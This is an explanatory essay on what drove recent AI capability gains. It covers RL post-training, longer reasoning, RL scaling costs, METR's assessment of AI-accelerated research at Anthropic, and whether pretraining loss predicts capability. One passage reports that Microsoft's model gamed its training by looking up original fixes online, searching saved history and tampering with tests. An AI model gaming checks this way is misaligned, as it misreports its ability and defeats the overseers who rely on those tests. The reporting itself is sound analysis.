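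These gains were free only in that the final training runs didn't cost much more. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. A cost estimate for the final run leaves out the extensive testing that post-training at scale requires, as well as the cost of any larger model that wrote training data for the smaller one.

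### One base model, several kinds of post-training

The cleanest public evidence comes from teams that post-trained the same base model in different ways. Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion weights. Its developer had already released a finished version, GLM-4.5-Air, and another team had used the same base for a model called INTELLECT-3. Chang and colleagues tested all three:

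| Benchmark | Type of task | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming contests | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs at a command line | 24.7 | 25.8 | 42.7 |
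| Tau2 Telecom | Customer service with tools | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |

The models differ by about three or four points on the science and mathematics questions, but by 17 to 60 points on tasks that require code or tools, which make up most of METR's suite. The comparison favors Rufus-Air somewhat, because Chang and colleagues ran the tool-based tests in the same scaffolds they had trained it in.

They also measured the model before and after each stage of RL:

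| Stage of RL | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General tool use | Tau2 Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Software agent | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |

Every stage raised its target score, but the software-repair stage added only two points. The model was already 15 points ahead of GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified before that stage. Chang and colleagues say that fine-tuning, which came before any RL, brought out much of the model's ability. They used nine million examples, many with answers written by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the fine-tuned model was copying reasoning that other developers had produced with RL. It beat GLM-4.5-Air at competition mathematics before any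 RL of its own.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) tests RL on a small base model with and without first fine-tuning it on answers from stronger models. Without fine-tuning, 30 steps of RL raised the model's score on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics from 21.7% to 24.9%. With fine-tuning, the model scored 43.0% to 48.7% after the same number of RL steps. Thirty steps is a very short run compared with Microsoft's thousands, but a developer with access to a strong reasoning model can gain much more by training on its answers than by repeating the RL on a small scale.

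*EngGPT2* (2026) reports scores for another open model at three points in its training. Fine-tuning raised its AIME 2026 score from 47 to 53, and a later post-training stage called APO raised it to 70. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose only from 50.4 to 57.3. Post-training improved mathematical reasoning much more than knowledge, as it did for Rufus-Air.

The opposite experiment keeps the post-training fixed and changes the base model. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three open base models identical fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens and tested them on SWE-bench Verified:

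| Base model | After identical fine-tuning | Developer's finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2 | 69.2 |

The best base model beat the worst by 33 points, whereas the developers' fuller post-training added only 7 to 10. This is strong evidence against crediting post-training with all of the improvement. It doesn't show that larger models do better, though, since the Qwen model has less than a third as many weights as Nemotron 3 Super. The results also compare models from different developers, so they may not show where one developer's gains come from when it improves a single line of models over two years.

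### Longer reasoning and better scaffolds

People often credit RL with gains that come partly from longer reasoning or better scaffolds. RL changes the weights once, before release. Longer reasoning takes extra compute every time someone uses the model, and a scaffold is software that can improve while the model stays the same.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks longer reasoning has mattered most. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models to compare longer reasoning with more reinforcement learning (RL). Matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning typically took 10,000 times as much RL compute, so a tenfold increase in RL compute helps about as much as letting the model reason three times longer. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* accordingly attributes most of the recent progress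 to the compute used to run models.

The gains from RL and from longer reasoning depend on each other, however. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at roughly ten minutes no matter how many tokens it could use, while GPT-5's rose to more than two hours. Extra reasoning was useful only to a model that RL had trained to use it. Ord also holds that RL helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the combined gain to credit to each. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how RL scales.

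RL can also improve a model without making it reason for longer. When Chang and colleagues trained their model to follow instructions, its score on IFBench rose by 14 points while its typical response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. Their web-search training also improved the model, while the median successful attempt shrank from 42,000 tokens to 33,000.

Scaffolds probably explain less of the time-horizon trend, because METR runs the models in its own scaffolds, and switching to a new one made no significant difference to most of the models it compared. Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 in a very simple loop with one tool for running commands and one for editing text. The model still solved 73.5% of SWE-bench Verified, seven points below Anthropic's reported score for Claude Opus 4.6.

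However, a model can learn through RL to use one particular scaffold well. To avoid this, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) varied the tools and prompts during RL, including tool formats that match those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. It reports that this improved results across all the scaffolds it targeted. Chang and colleagues' web-search agent kept a gain of three to five points when tested with a search service it had never used in training.

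### When RL stops being cheap

The most common objection is that RL's gains were a one-off. Developers could keep multiplying its compute only because they started with so little, and each new multiple now adds a lot to the cost of training.

How much capability each multiple buys depends on the shape of the returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which draws on more than 400,000 hours of chip time, models them with a curve that levels off. In one common form, the success rate after RL compute *C* is

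$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*₀ is the rate before RL, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 70% and a *B* of 1. Going from a tenth of *C*mid to *C*mid adds 20 points, the next tenfold increase adds another 20, and the one after that adds only 4.

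In the middle of the curve, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points, so a developer there sees steady progress and no sign of a ceiling. Microsoft reports this kind of steady climb over thousands of steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could hardly estimate the ceiling, because reaching it would have required far more compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a curve with a ceiling and a straight line without one both fitted its data almost perfectly. Both reliably predicted results at up to twice the compute used so far, though less reliably on coding and planning. That range is far too short to tell how near frontier models are to a ceiling.

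Even if each multiple of RL compute keeps bringing the same gain, the multiples get expensive. If RL already costs as much as pretraining, another 10,000-fold increase in RL would multiply the total cost of training by about 5,000. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this approach to require models to reason for longer when they are used, which raises costs for every user. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that post-training compute couldn't keep growing at its recent pace for much more than a year.

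Models also learn little from each hour of RL training. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. An attempt graded pass or fail gives the model at most one bit of information, even if it took 32,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, and each carries about one bit at the loss levels OpenAI has published. But a bit about whether the code worked may be far more useful to a programming agent than a bit about the next word of a web page.

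The 2026 models don't fit a simple version of this objection. If RL had run out of cheap compute in 2025, progress should have slowed to the old trend, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored above even the faster line METR fitted to models since 2024. Better pretraining may have taken over as the main driver of progress, as Pachocki's argument implies, or RL may have kept improving for reasons other than compute.

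Better RL tasks are the main candidate for a post-training explanation. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better RL environments, the tasks and graders on which models train. Chang and colleagues similarly found that the gains from their reasoning stage depended more on filtering out bad, trivial and impossible problems than on the RL formula. These gains don't end when RL compute catches up with pretraining compute. But the Redwood Research article also argues that steady improvement in environments is already part of the existing trend. If so, it can help sustain the trend, but faster progress would require an unusually large improvement in environments or another cause.

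### Tasks that a program can't check

The other main objection is that RL improves only the kind of work it trains on. But Microsoft found that adding mathematics and science problems to its software agent's training improved the agent's multi-step coding and tool use. Training on agent tasks did not affect its performance on mathematics and science. Reasoning skills therefore transfer to some extent, at least between tasks with clear success criteria.

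The transfer has limits even there. Microsoft's model scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Pro, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 53.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which also tests computer work with automatic checks, it scored 46.0% to Opus's 65.4%. Microsoft had trained it on repairing software but not on terminal jobs specifically. Different scaffolds could explain some of the gap, since Microsoft took its rivals' figures from their announcements.

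For work without a correct answer, developers replace the checking program with another model that scores the output. Chang and colleagues did this in their last stage, and their model's win rate in creative writing comparisons rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's version of the same base model, won 60.3%, and creative writing was the only one of the 20 benchmarks on which it stayed ahead. Chang and colleagues put this stage last to give their model less time to learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

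Checks written as code have loopholes too. Microsoft caught its model looking up the original fix online, searching a project's saved history for it, and tampering with the tests. Microsoft then restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before scoring. METR looks for the same kind of cheating in its own evaluations, so cheating would have to get past both developers and evaluators to inflate a time horizon.

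Some developers also reward models for more than passing tests. Cursor, which makes a code editor, rewards an agent for code that is correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor notes that real software work, unlike programming contests, requires the agent to explore a project, write its own tests and change as little as possible. If rewards of this kind work well, models should also improve on tasks that METR judges by hand. In November 2026, however, METR's researchers judged that none of the AI evaluations models had designed for them were useful.

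## The case that AI-assisted research is speeding up both

The third explanation for the recent speed-up is that AI companies now use their own models in research, which lets them find more improvements to both pretraining and post-training in a year. By August 2026, Claude wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Coding agents also launch and monitor training runs, build datasets and track down bugs.

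This cause lies one step further back than pretraining and post-training. A coding agent can't raise a new model's score directly. It can help a researcher find a cleaner way to filter text or repair a faulty RL grader, and that change then raises the score. Credit for a gain can therefore be split by stage of training or by what made the research possible. Suppose a new model gains ten points on some index, and that without AI tools its developers would have had time for only half of the improvements:

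| Source of the gain | Found only with AI help | Would have come anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Better post-training | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Pretraining could account for 60% of the gain and AI tools for 50%, because some of the tools' contribution may have come through better pretraining. The competing explanations to AI assistance are other things that make research more productive, such as hiring or more chips for experiments. A larger training run doesn't have to come from more productive research, because a company can buy more compute without discovering anything.

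### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

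METR held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff and saw an unusual amount of the company's internal data. METR's list of that data, which Zvi reproduces, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and RL, and training compute by area. METR also saw headcount, records crediting progress to particular employees, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

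Before the assessment, METR had reasons to doubt that it would find a large speed-up. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on growth in compute, so a speed-up that large would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year.

METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

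The result depends a good deal on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave results from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 is partly due to a low baseline. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record could be the better guide.

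METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, though compute could still have contributed to progress. If growth in compute had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and then continued at the same pace, everything else would have gone from supplying 0.5 units of progress a year to 1.4, which is 2.8 times as much. Research would therefore have had to speed up more than if compute growth had also accelerated.

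METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. If the share is 80%, Anthropic without AI would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would be multiplying that speed by about 1.6. METR thinks that AI's share has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

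METR also lists ways its conclusions could be wrong. The acceleration could be smaller than it thinks if other factors helped Anthropic's research more than METR allowed for, or if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The AECI also consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, where models may be improving fastest. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. METR adds that the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Anthropic's possible slow start is the most serious concern, because the estimate for all developers, which depends less on Anthropic's early record, is much lower.

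### What the unreleased models add

Zvi concedes that the released models alone could show a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. METR could also include models the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and the newer models raised METR's figure to 1.9.

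These models may add less information than three new points on a graph suggest. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of LessWrong posts, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, so dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same pretrained models. They differ from the public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

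dprkay also tried a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line. This fitted the data quite well, with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for Anthropic's staff to benefit from the new model, gave 1.69. On this reading, some of METR's 1.9 is a single gain from the move to the Mythos class, but a clear acceleration remains. METR's finding about compute makes the jump harder to explain, however. If Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's usual compute trend, dprkay reasons, then the weaker Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were probably well below it. dprkay also allows that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

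### How much more each researcher gets done

A second way to estimate AI's contribution is to ask researchers how much it helps them. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

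In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. When METR (2026) tried to measure the effect again, many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI was helping more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

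A survey published in May gave lower figures than Anthropic's polls. Respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast (METR, 2026). In answer to identically worded questions about different dates, they estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Value rises less than speed because people spend some of the time they save on work they would not have bothered to do before.

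Counting code avoids relying on self-reports, but it is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what an eightfold rise could mean for a researcher's total output, known as researcher uplift. The note gives Kwa's own view, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

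Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes that it took half of their time before AI, and that AI gives no help with the other half. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, total output is the product of the two kinds of work, each raised to the power of its share of time. If code output rises by a factor *M* and coding's share of time is β, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

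This model fixes how well extra code can stand in for other work, which nobody knows. Kwa therefore varied it, using the elasticity of substitution, a number that is low when two things are useful only together and high when one can replace the other. The eightfold rise in code then implies how much faster coding itself became and how researchers now divide their time:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
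|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code can replace other research work. If extra code is of little use by itself, researchers turn to other work, and they can only have produced eight times as much code if agents made coding extremely fast, which frees hours for thinking and planning. If code can replace other work, researchers code nearly all day, and a smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

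The weaker part of the argument is the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as wordy as its old code, the true increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this adjustment with a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers also write code they hardly need and would never have written by hand, and some may write it because working with agents is fun.

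Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times a quarter later. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025 and the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. AI probably also helps with some work other than coding, and a 1.3-fold gain there would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

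Others put the effect lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast by the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says an earlier self-reported fourfold gain is very unlikely, at least if it means that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

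### Waiting for experiments

Even a researcher who works much faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, and experiments need chips. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt for the overall speed of research, where *L* is how much faster people work and *C* is the increase in compute for experiments:

$$\text{research speed-up} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

With compute unchanged, large gains for researchers become smaller gains for the company:

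| Researcher uplift | Where the figure comes from | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | *My picture of the present in AI*, for engineering | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 2.1 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 3.9 |

If the formula is roughly right, the October polls can't be right, because a company whose research moved 3.9 times as fast should have improved its models more than METR observed. Kwa's central estimate gives a speed-up of 1.7, close to the 1.6 implied by METR's guess, but the match is partly luck because Kwa's data are from the spring and METR's guess is for October. METR's figure also includes progress from larger training runs. If those runs supplied half of the earlier progress, AI would have to be speeding up the rest about twofold, which requires an uplift of nearly 4 by Greenblatt's formula.

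OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much compute would cut research output by about 15%, and losing that much labor would cut it by about 24%. This implies that the agents speed up research by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. Hypothetical trades are hard to judge, and OpenAI's results may not match Anthropic's, but this estimate is well below a doubling.

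OpenAI's agents were also much better at some research jobs than others. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them, and 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. People have to do the tasks that agents can't, and these take up more of the working day as agents take over the others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees such tasks and compute as possible limits on its progress.

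So far, neither has stopped the growth. By its September report, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every eight hours of human labor, whereas in June they had done less than the humans. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI links this to wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and to more available compute, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

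At Anthropic, METR found no sign that a lack of ideas, data or compute would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Compute for experiments may also be growing quickly. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would multiply research speed by 1.6 a year even if AI tools stopped improving.

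### Whether Anthropic has reached a factor of two

The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, the company described the threshold as a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress attributable to AI, and said it was "well short" of that. In its August risk report, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

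METR also read a private version of that risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

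METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra went further in November, saying the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed. Anthropic maintained that month that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it.

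The two sides may disagree partly because they are counting different things. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has not doubled the pace. If the true figure is 3, the top of METR's range, the same 80% share means AI alone multiplies the pace by about 2.1. METR's range is therefore too wide to show whether AI alone has doubled the pace.

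### The speed-up that came before the tools

The biggest problem with this explanation is that AI progress had already sped up in 2024, when AI tools could do little research work. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that even in March 2025, AI made their work only 1.3 times as valuable, and self-reports tend to run high. Epoch AI links the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models and RL. Since the rate of progress nearly doubled in 2024 with hardly any help from AI, another doubling is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

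The timing of the more recent acceleration is also a problem for this explanation. A model that finishes training in October 2025 is built on ideas from months earlier, and researchers take time to learn to use a new tool well. dprkay guesses that progress in pretraining methods takes three to six months longer to show up than progress in post-training. The first part of the recent speed-up must therefore reflect research from before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, when agents helped much less. METR allows for this by giving other causes a large role in late 2025.

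If AI contributed little a year ago and contributes a lot now, either the other causes of progress have weakened as AI's contribution grew, or Anthropic is now moving faster than its average over the past year. dprkay suspects the second, with a speed-up of about 1.5x for much of 2026 and about 2x only recently.

Several of the other causes are still active. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities is growing by 1.5 to 2 times a year. Another researcher favored a cause that METR could describe only as a redacted "non-AI factor". METR's 80% is an informed judgement, since it weighed these accounts against data that outsiders can't see, but not all of its sources agreed.

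Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day METR published, in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce in full. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much," and he gives no figure for AI's share. He defends the redactions by saying that details of what is driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also repeats METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and its warning that the pace could increase further.

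OpenAI attributes the recent fall in its pretraining loss mainly to long-term research and compute, with automation playing a smaller role. This doesn't contradict METR, since it concerns a different company and only one stage of training. But it suggests that AI assistance may speed up pretraining research later than the rest of the work.

Jakub Pachocki thinks deep learning research could see a sudden run of discoveries like the one in mathematics, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his forecast that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027".

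## Whether pretraining loss predicts capability

Pachocki's forecast of rapid advances in pretraining matters for capability only if a base model that predicts text better also makes a better finished model. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, from Claude 1 to models still in internal use, and argued that lower loss only loosely predicts greater capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the central claim, that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". On this view, a model with a low loss should be at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may still beat it.

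Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, so Kaplan compared models within each company to see how their AECI scores changed while loss stayed the same.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The figures, as IT之家 reports them, all come from models released between May 2024 and April 2025:

| Model | Released | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Nearly equal to the next two | 130 |
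| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | Nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The three Claude models gained 10 points in eight months. Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year predicts a little over 9 in that time, so the company kept up its usual pace even though its base models were hardly any better at predicting text. Most of the gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

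OpenAI's models allow a more exact comparison. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o and no reasoning training. Its loss was 0.028 lower, meaning it gave the right token about 3% more probability on average, and it scored 10 points higher. o3's loss was only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored 22 points higher. If a 0.028 drop in loss adds 10 points, a 0.002 drop adds less than one, which leaves about 21 points for post-training and longer reasoning.

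At 13.6 points a year, GPT-4.5's 10-point gain equals about nine months of progress, and it came out nine months after GPT-4o. o3's 22-point gain equals about 19 months of progress, and it came out 11 months after GPT-4o. By this measure, the better base model only kept OpenAI on trend, while reasoning put it eight months ahead.

Across the four OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and AECI is about +0.08, which is essentially zero. It would be strongly negative if loss predicted how capable a finished model would be. But four models are a small sample, and Kaplan chose them to illustrate a point. They also aren't independent, since GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and OpenAI probably built both on the same base model or closely related ones.

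### What the comparison tests

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 is nearly a controlled experiment because the base model stayed the same while the post-training changed. The comparison shows that post-training can raise capability a great deal without lowering pretraining loss, a point Pachocki doesn't dispute.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the only pair in Kaplan's figures that come close to testing whether a lower loss produces a stronger model when post-training stays the same. The model with the lower loss scored 10 points higher, but some of that difference may come from post-training, which was not necessarily identical for the two models.

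The figures also don't show what happens when a developer improves both stages. If the gains add up, GPT-4.5's base model with o3's post-training would score about 127 + 10 + 22 = 159. If a better base model also makes RL more productive, as Pachocki's view implies, it would score higher. The closest real model is GPT-5.5, whose base model had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's. But it came out in 2026, after OpenAI's RL methods had improved, so even a score well above 159 wouldn't show that a better base model makes RL more productive.

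The sizes of the gains also depend on the index. If recent benchmarks favor reasoning models, as Lewis suspects, an index built from them may understate how much a base model improves by knowing more. Models need not all be tested on the same benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores for OpenAI's models may come from different tests than its scores for Claude. If Lewis is also right that a one-point gain on a capability index doesn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale, we can't conclude that o3's gain was 2.2 times GPT-4.5's.

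The models' ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use Anthropic's internal benchmarks, also puts GPT-4.5 below o1 and o1 below o3. So anyone judging by pretraining loss alone would have picked the wrong OpenAI model as the strongest of early 2025.

### OpenAI's curve after GPT-5.2

All of Kaplan's examples come from a period in which loss hardly changed, at least at OpenAI. Something that stays constant can't explain why other things rise, but that doesn't show how much difference it makes when it does change. In 2026, it changed a lot:

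| OpenAI model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.2 | Late 2025 | Close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Close to GPT-4.5's |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | About 0.82 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2026 | About 0.76 |

Zvi dates the new improvement to GPT-5.3, puts GPT-6.2 far ahead of GPT-5.2 on this measure, and notes that OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead still. The early part of the fall in pretraining loss only returned it to a previous level, since GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. Loss then reached new lows, falling by about 0.12 from GPT-5.5 to the mathematics model, compared with 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

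The balance between pretraining and post-training may therefore have shifted. As Zvi argues, post-training and reasoning can account for nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but this doesn't apply to the models that followed, because their base models were improving too. Anthropic's November 2026 model fits the same pattern, with a much lower loss and a much higher score than its predecessors.

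How much the lower loss contributed is another matter. The 10 points that went with a drop of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 can be turned into a forecast. Starting from o3, and assuming no progress in post-training at all, a base model with a loss of 0.76 should reach

$$149 + 10 \times \frac{0.902 - 0.76}{0.028} \approx 200$$

Anthropic's strongest released models scored about 162 on the AECI in the summer of 2026. A score of 200 would have put OpenAI about 38 points ahead, or nearly three years of progress at the old pace, and everyone who used both companies' models would have noticed. The forecast is far too high, even though it leaves out every improvement in RL since o3.

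There are several possible reasons. Better post-training may have supplied some of GPT-4.5's 10 points, which would make the exchange rate too high. The AECI has few benchmarks hard enough for the newest models, so it may miss some of what they can do, and the mathematics results suggest it does. Part of the fall in loss may also reflect something narrower than general ability. Pachocki expects small drops in loss to bring larger gains as it nears its unknown floor, which would push the forecast even higher. So loss can help rank base models from one company, but nobody has shown how to convert it into points on a capability index.

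### A test made of OpenAI's own code

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Because the text stays the same, a change in the score has to come from the model or from the way OpenAI calculates the loss. However, in a footnote to the essay that OpenAI published, Pachocki says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of what OpenAI trained them on. He chose code because OpenAI relies on this figure most, and he suggests also judging the older models on general text.

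The same problem could affect newer models to a lesser degree. Some of the drop in loss in 2026 could come from extra code in the training mix, and a separate loss curve for ordinary prose would show how much.

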